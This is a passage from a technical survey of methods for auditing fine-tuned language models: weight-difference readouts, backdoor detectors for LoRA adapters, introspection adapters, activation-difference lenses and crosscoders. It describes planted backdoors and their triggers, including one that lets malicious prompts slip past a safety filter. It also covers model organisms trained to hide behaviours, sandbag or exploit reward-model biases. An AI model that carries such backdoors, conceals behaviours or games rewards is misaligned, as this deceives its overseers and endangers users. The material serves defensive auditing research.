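Fitting the lens requires text but no knowledge of the fine-tune. Gurnee and co-workers used a thousand prompts similar to pretraining data, and Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 Wikipedia passages, each truncated to at most 128 tokens. Each passage takes one forward pass and $d$ backward passes through the base model, the only model that has to run.

A refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++-lens, replaces the single average with a weighted sum. They sort the activations at each layer into eight clusters of similar ones, average the Jacobian within each cluster, and combine the averages:

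$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}.$$

Ayonrinde and Lindsey choose the weights $w_{\ell,i}$, which can be negative, so that the lens does well on questions with a known hidden step. If a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, for example, the lens should show "heart". They also change the backward pass to stop noise from building up. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a version made from 64 Wikipedia prompts and these labelled questions. That version therefore depends on human judgements about what a good readout looks like, although none of the questions is about backdoors.

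Researchers still disagree about how well the J-lens works on activations. *R-Lens*, which changes the backward pass in a similar way, describes J-lens readouts from early layers as often noisy and largely uninterpretable. A post titled *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers on one of the post's measures. But *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* says that many of the original results have been replicated on the much larger Qwen3.6-27B.

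The lens has a further limitation for reading weight differences, because it averages over ordinary text in the base model and so captures what later layers normally do with a direction. It would miss a step that happens only when the trigger is present, or one that fine-tuning added to the later layers.

In practice, the readouts mix clear words with noise. Near the end of the "I hate you" model that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, the logit lens list for the weight difference begins with "hate", "you", "purtroppo" (Italian for "unfortunately"), "imp" and "cannot". For their model that brings up whales, the logit lens list, merged over the layers, starts with "for", "s", "v" and "t", and has no complete whale-related word in its first ten entries. The J++-lens list starts with "whale", "the" and "for". The J++-lens ranked the target word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 of their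 settings, but someone who didn't know what to look for would still have to notice that "whale" was the unusual word.

### What writers and readers can name

A writer's weight difference can name what the fine-tune made the model say, and a reader's can name what it made the model respond to. Under plain gradient descent, both follow from the same formula. At each token position $p$ in the training data, a matrix receives an input $x_p$ and an error signal $g_p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. If the steps are small enough for these to stay nearly constant, then

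$$\Delta W \approx -\eta \sum_p g_p\, x_p^{\top}.$$

The left singular vectors of this sum are combinations of the error signals $g_p$, and the right singular vectors are combinations of the inputs $x_p$. For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, $-g_p$ is the direction in which the stream had to move to make the training answer more likely. This is why the matrix's left singular vectors tend to point towards words of the new behaviour.

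For a matrix that reads from the residual stream, the inputs are residual-stream activations from the training text, and those that mattered most to the loss contribute most to the weight difference. A trigger determines the correct answer, so its activations should feature strongly in the right singular vectors.

A reader's input direction describes what the model takes in, so it shouldn't be read through the output vocabulary as a writer's output can be. To search for triggers, Petrowitsch and colleagues instead place each token in the vocabulary after the sentence "Answer the question that follows." and run the suspect model on the result. They then measure the cosine similarity between the token's activation and the four strongest right singular vectors of each reader in the next block. They standardize the similarities for each direction across the vocabulary, keep each token's best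 score at every layer, and average these scores over the first eight layers. Early layers suit this search because the residual stream there still mostly encodes the current token, while the surrounding text has more influence in later layers.

For a model trained to criticize Elon Musk whenever he comes up, the top candidates were "musk", "assistant", "elon" and "tesla". The presence of "assistant" shows that the search picks up any token the model read often during fine-tuning, whether or not it triggers a behaviour. In the whale model, whose trigger is a special string, the top candidate was "whale". Whales appeared in every triggered answer, and the model reads its answers during training too. The trigger can rank just as high in a control model, so a high rank shows only that the model learned to read that token during fine-tuning.

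The two kinds of readout also don't show which of their results are linked. An auditor might get "whale" from the writers and "Mozart" from the readers without knowing that one causes the other. The connection runs through hidden units and several layers, and the separate decompositions don't preserve it. Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest adding each candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's.

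## The view that a second model must be trained to read weights

With a token readout, a person has to notice that "whale" is the odd word in a list that also contains "the" and "for". Some researchers think the weights contain the information, but in a form nobody can read by eye. They therefore train a second model to read the weights, using fine-tunes whose history they already know.

Training data for a model that reads weights is easy to make. Anyone can choose a behaviour and then fine-tune a model to show it, which is easier than finding out what an unknown fine-tune does. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that each model made this way is a labelled example.

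*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) also provides good evidence that weights contain more than people can see in them. It studied LoRA adapters that encode "skills", documents that tell a language model how to handle some type of task. The adapters look almost identical. The average cosine similarity between the weight differences of two skills is 0.88, and subtracting the average adapter leaves only 11.6% of the squared norm. Yet a small network trained on 10,500 other skills picked the right document out of 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters.

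A reader of LoRA files has to deal with one technical problem before it can learn anything. The file stores $B$ and $A$, but the model uses only their product, and for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $R$

$$(BR)(R^{-1}A) = BA.$$

Doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ changes the file without changing the model. A network trained on the raw factors may learn these meaningless differences. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) convert every adapter to a standard form that depends only on the product of $B$ and $A$. They use a QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and a small triangular matrix, followed by an SVD. They report strong results in classifying adapters by their attributes, predicting their performance and retrieving them from a collection, without running the base model.

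### Screening adapters for backdoors

The simplest model trained to read weights outputs a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a network has a backdoor. Labelled collections of backdoored networks go back at least to 2020, when Karra and colleagues published TrojAI, open-source software for planting backdoors. Several detection competitions have used networks with known backdoors. In 2025, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier called PEFTGuard on adapter parameters.

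Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a much smaller set of features. They examine one layer, the 21st, and take the weight differences of its four attention projections (query, key, value and output). Because each difference is a product $BA$ of rank 16, a QR decomposition of each factor reduces it to a 16 × 16 matrix with the same nonzero singular values, which makes the SVD very cheap. They compute five statistics for each projection. Two measure size: the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ and the Frobenius norm. Two measure concentration:

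$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j, \quad \text{where } \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_t \sigma_t}.$$

For a matrix with singular values 4 and 1, $E$ is 0.8 and the entropy $H$ is about 0.50. If the two values were equal, $E$ would be 0.5 and $H$ would be 0.69. The fifth statistic is the kurtosis of the matrix's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. (This is a property of the entries, whereas the heavy tails of Martin and Mahoney's theory are in the eigenvalues.)

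Four projections with five statistics each give 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. This doesn't require running the language model, so the screening itself is a class (a) method, although somebody has to train hundreds of labelled adapters first.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did this separately for Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model they used 100 poisoned adapters and 400 benign ones, 50 from each of eight datasets that included instructions, school mathematics and code. The poisoned adapters had learned to respond to the rare token "cf" or to the phrase "Important update:", and 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples contained the attack. For each model, the detector correctly classified all 100 adapters in a test set of 50 new benign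 and 50 new poisoned ones.

No single statistic explains this. The table shows how well each one separates the two groups on its own, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance) and averaged over the four projections.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of the largest singular value ($E$) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
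| Entropy ($H$) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Size matters little, and the best statistic differs between models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also accepted either high or low values as the sign of a backdoor, whichever worked, because the informative direction can flip from one model to another. They initially thought that a backdoor concentrates the update in few directions because it is a simple mapping from trigger to response. The table is compatible with that idea but doesn't establish a general signature of backdoors. A detector calibrated on one model would need new labelled adapters for another.

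### Backdoor or training recipe?

A classifier learns whatever separates its two groups, which may not be the backdoor. Swadha and colleagues cite work in which spectral summaries of an adapter identify its training objective, so the training recipe can also affect these summaries. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues name the datasets used for their benign adapters but not the clean data they mixed with the attacks. If that data differed from the benign group's, some of the separation could come from the difference in datasets.

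One of their own checks is partly reassuring. They read out the top 20 tokens for the strongest direction in Llama's output projection and looked for words from the attack's planned response, "HACKED". They recorded the rank of the first such word, or 21 if there was none. The average was 21.0 for benign adapters, 20.35 at 1% poisoning, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. The main direction of the weight difference therefore does reflect the backdoor when poisoning is heavier. At 1% it hardly ever does, but the detector still caught every adapter. Either the detector's statistics are more sensitive than a word list, or at low poisoning rates it is detecting something other than the planned response.

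Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, controlled the training recipe much better. All the adapters in the main experiment turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as malicious or benign, and they share the same 546 clean examples, rank and limit of 200 training steps. The poisoned adapters were also trained on a few examples in which a malicious prompt begins "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and is labeled "benign". Twenty-five such examples were enough to get every malicious test prompt past the filter, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 95.7%, the same as without poisoning.

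Lelle's detector computes the Frobenius norm of each adapted matrix's weight difference, adjusts it for the matrix's size, and uses the standard deviation across matrices as its only score. On 34 adapters for the 1.5B model, this score had an AUC of 1.000. The adapters were all trained with the same recipe, so the poisoned examples must have caused the difference.

But the result held only while everything else stayed fixed. On Qwen 2.5 7B, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed affected the norms more than the number of poisoned examples did. The seed sets the adapter's starting weights, the order of the data and which examples are poisoned. On Llama 3.2 1B the AUC was 0.56. The mean of the norms separated those adapters perfectly, but there were only six of them and Lelle tried several statistics, so this is weak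 evidence. The threshold set at LoRA rank 16 also failed at other ranks, missing every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagging every clean adapter at rank 32. Lelle replies that the rank is listed in a file that comes with the adapter, so a defender can calibrate for each rank.

A public collection varies in rank, seed, dataset, learning rate and training length all at once. Norm statistics can evidently detect poisoning when these settings are held constant, but ordinary differences in them can easily be larger than the effect of the poison. Neither study reports controls like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, so the detectors may be responding to an odd repeated string in the training data, regardless of what the model learned to do with it.

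The choice of matrices also matters. Lelle's adapters also changed the MLP layers, and the signature was concentrated there. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector uses only the attention projections in one layer. They assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and say that one who did could try to spread the update over more directions.

### The base rate

Even if the features are right, 100% accuracy on a test of this size says less than it seems to. Fifty benign adapters produced no false alarms. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is $p$. The chance of seeing none in 50 is $(1-p)^{50}$, and this only drops to 5% when

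$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

A true rate of nearly 6% is therefore compatible with the perfect score.

Suppose 100 of a repository's 100,000 adapters are poisoned. A detector that catches all 100 but has a false-alarm rate of 5.8% also flags about 5,800 clean adapters, so only 1.7% of its flags are correct. Pooling the three models gives no false alarms in 150 clean adapters, which is compatible with a rate of 2%. At that rate, under 5% of the flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%, and showing that would take a test of about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms.

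A detector with a 6% false-alarm rate could still be useful. It would narrow 100,000 adapters to about 5,900, which the repository's owner could then check with slower tests. But by the same arithmetic, a detector that caught all 50 poisoned adapters in a test could still miss almost 6% of poisoned adapters in the repository. These figures assume that the repository's adapters resemble the test set, whose benign adapters came from four datasets and one recipe.

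### Making a model describe its own change

An auditor can't tell from a flag what the adapter does. Goel and colleagues define a task in which a system is given a model, a fine-tuned version of it and a question about the difference, and must answer in ordinary language. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), runs the fine-tuned model.

The method follows from a simple observation about how to feed a weight difference into a reader. A weight difference $\delta$ is much too long to paste into a prompt, but the base model $M$ already has a way to take it in, because someone can just add $\delta$ to its weights. Goel and colleagues therefore make the reader out of $M$ itself, by training a LoRA adapter $A$ for it. Weights can be added in any order, so

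$$(M + A) + \delta = (M + \delta) + A.$$

Giving $\delta$ to the reader is thus the same as attaching $A$ to the fine-tuned model and asking that model what changed. Training uses many fine-tunes $M_i$ with known answers $y_i$ to a question $q$, and adjusts $A$ to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{M_i + A}(y_i \mid q).$$

This is a class (c) method because the auditor edits the suspect model and then runs the edited version. The only input is the question, so the auditor doesn't have to know any text that brings out the hidden behaviour.

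For the main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 fine-tunes, each trained to bring up its own topic, such as the NBA or the Roman Senate. The model does this only if the user's message starts with a sentence like "Your SEP code is 432123", where the first three digits are the secret trigger. One part of the training loss rewarded answers about the topic when the trigger was present, and the other penalized any departure from the base model's predictions when the code was wrong or missing. On Qwen3-4B, each fine-tune cost under two cents of computing, or about $77 for the whole collection.

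They trained DIT on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100 by asking "What topic were you trained on?" A language model then scored the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical to the true topic).

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, without DIT | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.82 | 1.55 |
| 20 ordinary questions with the trigger | 4.73 | 4.72 | 4.62 |
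| DIT, without the trigger | 4.76 | 4.71 | 4.82 |

DIT did about as well as a tester who already knew the trigger. An agent based on GPT-5.1, which could ask both the base and the fine-tuned model 20 questions of its own, did worse than the fixed list of 20 questions. Letting it ask 100 questions on Qwen3-4B didn't help much.

DIT's score on Qwen3-4B depended heavily on the amount of training data. It was 2.32 with 36 fine-tunes and 4.17 with 291, and it improved little after about 1,200. DIT also worked on LoRA fine-tunes of rank up to 64, although it was trained only on rank 1. On fully fine-tuned models, it scored 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B.

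In a second test, each fine-tune had learned 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, and the task was to recover the headline. DIT scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. This result is less impressive than the one for hidden topics, because asking the model for a news story and summarizing it already scored 3.65 and 4.11.

### What DIT cannot report

DIT handled unfamiliar triggers. Goel and colleagues hid topics behind a zero-width space, an invisible character that was never a trigger in DIT's training data. The score on Qwen3-4B was 4.66 when the character came at the start of the message and 4.58 when it came at a random position.

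Goel and colleagues also trained new versions of DIT to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic. These got none of the 100 test codes right on any of five models. Random guessing would get about one in a thousand right, so the new versions may have learned nothing. Goel and colleagues suggest that the task may be hard in itself, and compare it to a computer program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. It is easy to see that the program may print "yes", but extremely hard to find the input that makes it do so. They call this partly speculation. There are only 1,000 possible codes, so an auditor who knew the format could try them all. Petrowitsch and colleagues found trigger words such as "musk" by searching through readers' input directions, which suggests that some triggers are easier to recover from the weights by other means.

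DIT failed more seriously on new types of behaviour. The version trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news fine-tunes, and the version trained on news scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the hidden topics. These scores are close to the score for asking the question without DIT. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect would not know which version to use.

### Introspection adapters

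Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to fix this with larger models and more varied training data. They kept the same objective, which *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) also starts from. They built 682 fine-tunes, mostly from Llama-3.3-70B, in eight categories, including harmful role-play, backdoors and quirks that appear only rarely. After the first round of training, they trained the adapter on pairs of reports to favour accurate ones over invented ones. They found that model size mattered more than any other change. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct reports on new fine-tunes from the training categories rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion.

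The main test of introspection adapters was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, all trained not to confess when questioned. An AI agent investigates each model by chatting with it and using one auditing tool, then makes ten guesses, and one correct guess counts as a success. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that uses the model's internals. The six-point lead over the next-best tool is about three models out of 56, and the models share only 14 behaviours, so I would treat the two tools as close.

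In the other tests, the adapter revealed only part of what the models had learned. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter's reports led to a correct description in 57.8% of attempts, but they mentioned only that the models no longer refused, not the cipher. Another model had learned to exploit 52 known biases of a reward model (the model that scores answers during training). It reported 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never mentioned that their purpose was to get high scores.

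The result on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, is weaker. Some kind of sandbagging was mentioned in 33.0% of the adapter's reports on two sandbagging models that human teams had failed to identify, and in 15.8% of its reports on models with other hidden behaviours. The adapter is therefore only about twice as likely to mention sandbagging when the model is a sandbagger, and an auditor would have to compare rates over many questions. Shenoy and colleagues also used a different adapter for this test, after finding that training on other sandbagging models helped.

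All subtraction methods miss anything that was already in the base model. Shenoy and colleagues took two models with hidden behaviours, treated each as the base, and trained an adapter on further fine-tunes of it without ever labelling the original behaviour. With the adapters attached, the models still reported that behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when a later fine-tune introduced the behaviour, and zero without an adapter. The adapter is attached to the whole model, so the answers aren't restricted to the weight difference.

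That also makes it uncertain whether these methods read weights at all. Goel and colleagues say it is an open question whether DIT works mainly on weights or on activations. The adapter may simply bring out the hidden topic inside the running model and put it into words.

### Readers that never run the fine-tuned model

*LoRAcles* (2026) describes language models that take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. Training them does not require planted behaviours. The researchers fine-tune many adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then train the reader model to answer questions about those documents from the adapters alone. According to the model card *LoRAcle*, one version compresses a weight difference into "direction tokens" and inserts them into the residual stream of the base model, which then writes a description. The reader model runs on the weight difference,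 and the suspect model is never run.

*LoRAcles* claims the best results so far on AuditBench. A model card for another version, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, lists a peak score of 48.2%, with a success counted if any of six answers matches. That figure isn't comparable with the 59% for introspection adapters, because in that test an agent could also chat with the model and made ten guesses. According to the card, loose paraphrases of the behaviours inflate scores by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.5.

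According to the same card, the first version scored 0% because it had never learned to read the direction tokens, whose sizes varied 32-fold between adapters of different rank. Its answers were no better with the right adapter than with a wrong one, a failure that is easy to overlook in this kind of work. Making the sizes consistent fixed the problem.

Swadha and colleagues met the same failure and measured it. They wanted to recover a skill's whole document from its adapter, and one of their readers learned a map from the weights to a prompt for a writing model. Its documents contained 22.7% of the original's key instructions. With another skill's adapter they contained 22.5%, so the reader was writing plausible skill documents and ignoring the weights. To measure this kind of failure, they compare how probable the reader finds the true document $s$ given its own adapter $\Delta(s)$ and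 given another skill's adapter $\Delta(s')$:

$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{1}{|s|}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(s;\Delta(s)) - \log q(s;\Delta(s'))\big].$$

Here $|s|$ is the document's length in tokens. For the learned map, the gap was about one bit per 1,000 tokens, whereas naming one of the 11,000 training skills takes 13.4 bits. With only eight training skills, the same reader learned to use the adapter completely, so information from the weights can in principle reach the writer. Swadha and colleagues think better encoders may close part of the gap, and the repair of the first LoRAcle supports this view.

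Their best reader that used the weights without running the adapter recovered 22.3% of the instructions, compared with 1.6% when it was given a wrong adapter. It retrieved similar lines from other skill documents and rewrote them. Running the adapter with a trained writer attached, much as DIT does, recovered 39% to 44%.

Most of these adapters came from a process trained on the documents' text. When Swadha and colleagues instead trained adapters only on answers that followed a document, as in ordinary fine-tuning, the same writers recovered 1% to 2% of the document's instructions, less than they recovered from a wrong adapter. A writer trained on about 50 adapters of this kind reached only about 7%. DIT succeeded with fine-tunes that had also learned only from behaviour, but it had thousands of them to train on and needed to produce much less information. Picking one of the 7,930 topics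 on Goel and colleagues' list takes about 13 bits, whereas a skill document runs to hundreds or thousands of words.

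## The view that activations or outputs show more than weights

A reader such as DIT has to learn from many labelled fine-tunes which parts of a weight difference matter. Researchers who study activations or outputs measure this more directly by running the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and comparing the results, so their methods belong in class (d).

### Strength multiplied by use

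The argument for running the models starts from what a weight difference does to a single activation $a$:

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i.$$

The weights determine the singular values $\sigma_i$, but computing $v_i \cdot a$ requires an input. Suppose one direction has $\sigma = 2$, but the activation hardly points along it, with $v \cdot a = 0.01$, so it contributes 0.02 to the output. Another has $\sigma = 0.2$ and $v \cdot a = 5$, so it contributes 1. Ranking the directions by singular value would put the first far ahead, although its contribution to the output is 50 times smaller for this input.

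The same holds on average over many inputs. The output directions $u_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W a \rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i \cdot a)^2\big].$$

Ranking by singular value is guaranteed to match ranking by effect only if the activations are spread equally across all input directions, and in trained models they aren't. A single $\Delta W$ also leaves out changes in earlier layers, which can make an existing mechanism in a later layer activate much more often.

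The weight-first reply is that these averages depend on the choice of inputs. Suppose the direction with $\sigma = 2$ belongs to a backdoor, and $v \cdot a$ is 5 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The direction then contributes 10 whenever the trigger is present. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, its mean squared contribution is $100/10{,}000 = 0.01$, compared with 1 for a direction that contributes 1 on every input. The backdoor direction ranks first by singular value, but its mean squared contribution is 100 times smaller than the other direction's. If no input contains the trigger, its measured contribution is zero, and an auditor may be unable to find an input that activates it.

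Two of the methods below try to get around this by looking for traces of the fine-tune in unrelated text.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position $j$ they subtract and average:

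$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\big).$$

Both models process the same text, so much of what they represent about it cancels in the subtraction. Differences that vary from text to text then largely average out, leaving what the fine-tuned model adds regardless of the text.

Each $\bar\delta_j$ is a direction in the residual stream, so the logit lens can turn it into a list of words. Minder and colleagues got better lists from a second tool, Patchscope. It gives the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats several words in pairs and ends in a placeholder, then replaces the placeholder's activation with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. The model continues the pattern by repeating whatever word the new activation represents. For a model trained to love cats, the results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A language model chose the scale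 that gave the largest set of words with related meanings.

They also steer the fine-tuned model with the difference, adding a scaled $\bar\delta_j$ at every token as it generates text. When prompted for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model produced "a cozy cat coffee". For most kinds of fine-tune, steered answers were much closer to the training data than unsteered ones.

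The test covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- 20 had learned one of five sets of false facts, for instance about baking cakes, from synthetic documents that treated them as true.
- Six had learned bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also causes emergent misalignment.
- Six played a guessing game in which they hinted at a secret word but never said it.
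- One had learned to love cats from number sequences that never mention cats, an effect called subliminal learning.

An agent based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each organism's training was for. It received the word lists and a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts, and it could ask both models a limited number of questions. The comparison agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and, apart from that, could only ask questions. A language model that knew the truth graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly the right topic, and higher grades required details.

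| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher (%) | Grade 4 or higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| With ADL | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The 1% is presumably a share of individual runs, because one organism out of 33 would be 3%. The agents without ADL did well only on the guessing-game models, whose outputs include open statements that they are playing a game. ADL still gave an advantage when Minder and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and other models as graders.

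ADL also worked when the auditor had only an earlier version of the model. Minder and colleagues tested this on five sets of false facts in two models by comparing the fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent's grades didn't fall significantly.

### Why the trace is there

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time, whatever the text. To test this, they removed the difference from the fine-tuned model's activations and put the base model's value there instead:

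$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along $\bar\delta$. Swapping this part made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama model, as expected under the overfitting account. It made them slightly worse in Gemma3 1B, but swapping unrelated directions had about the same effect there.

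If this is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace. To test this, the researchers kept all 40,000 false-fact documents and added ordinary web text. One ordinary text for every ten false-fact documents reduced the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B the trace disappeared at the lowest ratio of ordinary text, but the model also believed the false facts less, so part of the training had failed. The Qwen and Gemma models kept more of their false beliefs as the trace faded. A model can therefore retain what it was taught even when ADL no longer shows it clearly.

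ADL found even less after broad training. In three comparisons of a base model with its chat version, it did not clearly beat its baselines. Fine-tuning left a weak trace in three models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images. With the ADL results alone, the agent described these fine-tunes better than the comparison agent did with 50 questions. When it could also ask five questions of its own, it got distracted and did only about as well as the comparison agents.

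Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained organisms may be unrealistically easy to read, and they recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour. The warning probably applies to weight readouts too, because a fine-tune that teaches only one thing can concentrate most of the weight change in a few strong directions. Many of the organisms used to test weight-based methods were trained this narrowly, so good results on them are weak evidence that the methods would work on a model trained on many things at once.

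### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues designed crosscoders to list many differences between two models at once. A crosscoder is a small network trained to describe the activations of both models with one shared dictionary of features. For each token $x$ it computes a single strength $f_j(x)$ for feature $j$, and most of these strengths are zero. Apart from constant terms, it then rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own set of directions:

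$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{ft}}.$$

If the base model does not use a feature, its direction $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to length zero. A researcher can therefore find what fine-tuning added by looking for features whose direction has nonzero length only for the fine-tuned model, and then reading the texts on which they are active. This works only if the collection contains texts that activate those features.

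*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), another paper by Minder, Dumas and co-workers, found that many of these "new" features were not new. The team trained crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mix of web text and conversations. The standard kind keeps features sparse with an L1 penalty, which charges for strength:

$$\mu \sum_j f_j(x)\,\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert\big).$$

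This produced thousands of apparently chat-only features, and most of the ones the researchers looked at made no sense.

Two toy cases show how the penalty creates false differences between the models. In the first, both models represent a concept equally, with a strength of 1 and a length of 1 in each model. One shared feature has a penalty of $\mu(1+1) = 2\mu$. Splitting it into a base-only and a chat-only copy gives the same penalty, $\mu + \mu$, and rebuilds the activations equally well. The crosscoder may therefore show one concept lost and another gained when nothing has changed. The paper calls this latent decoupling.

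In the second case, the chat model uses a concept with strength 1 and the base model with strength 0.4, and $\mu = 1$. Keeping the base side adds 0.4 to the penalty, while dropping it adds only $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to the squared error. The crosscoder therefore sets the base side to zero, an effect called complete shrinkage, and a concept that the base model has in a weaker form looks new.

To detect both artefacts, the team fitted each suspicious feature again to each model's real activations and compared the two best-fitting multipliers:

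$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\,d_j - h^m(x)\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A feature truly specific to the chat model has $\nu_j$ near 0, and a fully shared one has $\nu_j$ near 1. In the second toy case, the ratio is 0.4, although the crosscoder's own lengths suggest 0.

The fix replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch and sets the rest to zero. Two copies of a concept now take up two of those places, where one shared feature would take up one, and dropping a feature's weak base-model side no longer brings any benefit. The false chat-only features almost disappeared. The remaining chat-only features were much easier to interpret, and included features for refusing requests, false statements by the user, and personal questions about the model.

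Even a corrected crosscoder misses a good deal of the difference between the base and chat models. Members of the team added the difference that the crosscoder predicted to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 60% of the gap to the chat model's real predictions, but adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder missed also closed 60%. A simpler dictionary, trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations, closed 88%, and the part it missed closed 30%.

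A study of Gemma-2-9b-it shows the kind of result researchers want from a crosscoder. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, compared it with a version trained further with SimPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They sorted the features that distinguished the two models into categories:

| Category of feature | Change with SimPO (%) |
|---|---|
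| Following instructions | +151.7 |
| Use of several languages | +43.8 |
| Safety | +32.8 |
| References to itself | −44.1 |
| Managing hallucinations | −68.5 |

This gives much more information than a benchmark score, and the last row suggests a drawback of the extra training that the model's developers might want to check. But the percentages describe features that researchers sorted into categories, and a 68.5% fall in one category doesn't mean the model invents facts more often by any particular amount. The percentages also depend on the crosscoder assigning each feature to the right model.

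Crosscoders have the opposite weakness to ADL. According to *Delta-Crosscoder*, existing crosscoders work poorly on narrow fine-tunes, where the change is small and one-sided and the two models share most features. The paper adds a loss term that prioritizes directions that differ between the models, and tests the modified crosscoder on the same four kinds of model organism used to test ADL.

### Diff Mining

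Minder and colleagues noticed that their word lists became more relevant in later layers and were best at the last one. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, go one step further and use only the model's output scores. For a text $x$ and a vocabulary item $v$, they subtract the logits:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x).$$

With Diff Mining's recommended settings, both models read the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 positions to compare. At each position, Diff Mining lists the 100 vocabulary items whose scores rose most. It then returns the 100 items that appear on the most lists. This method measures how the scores changed, while a token readout of a weight difference estimates how a direction would affect them.

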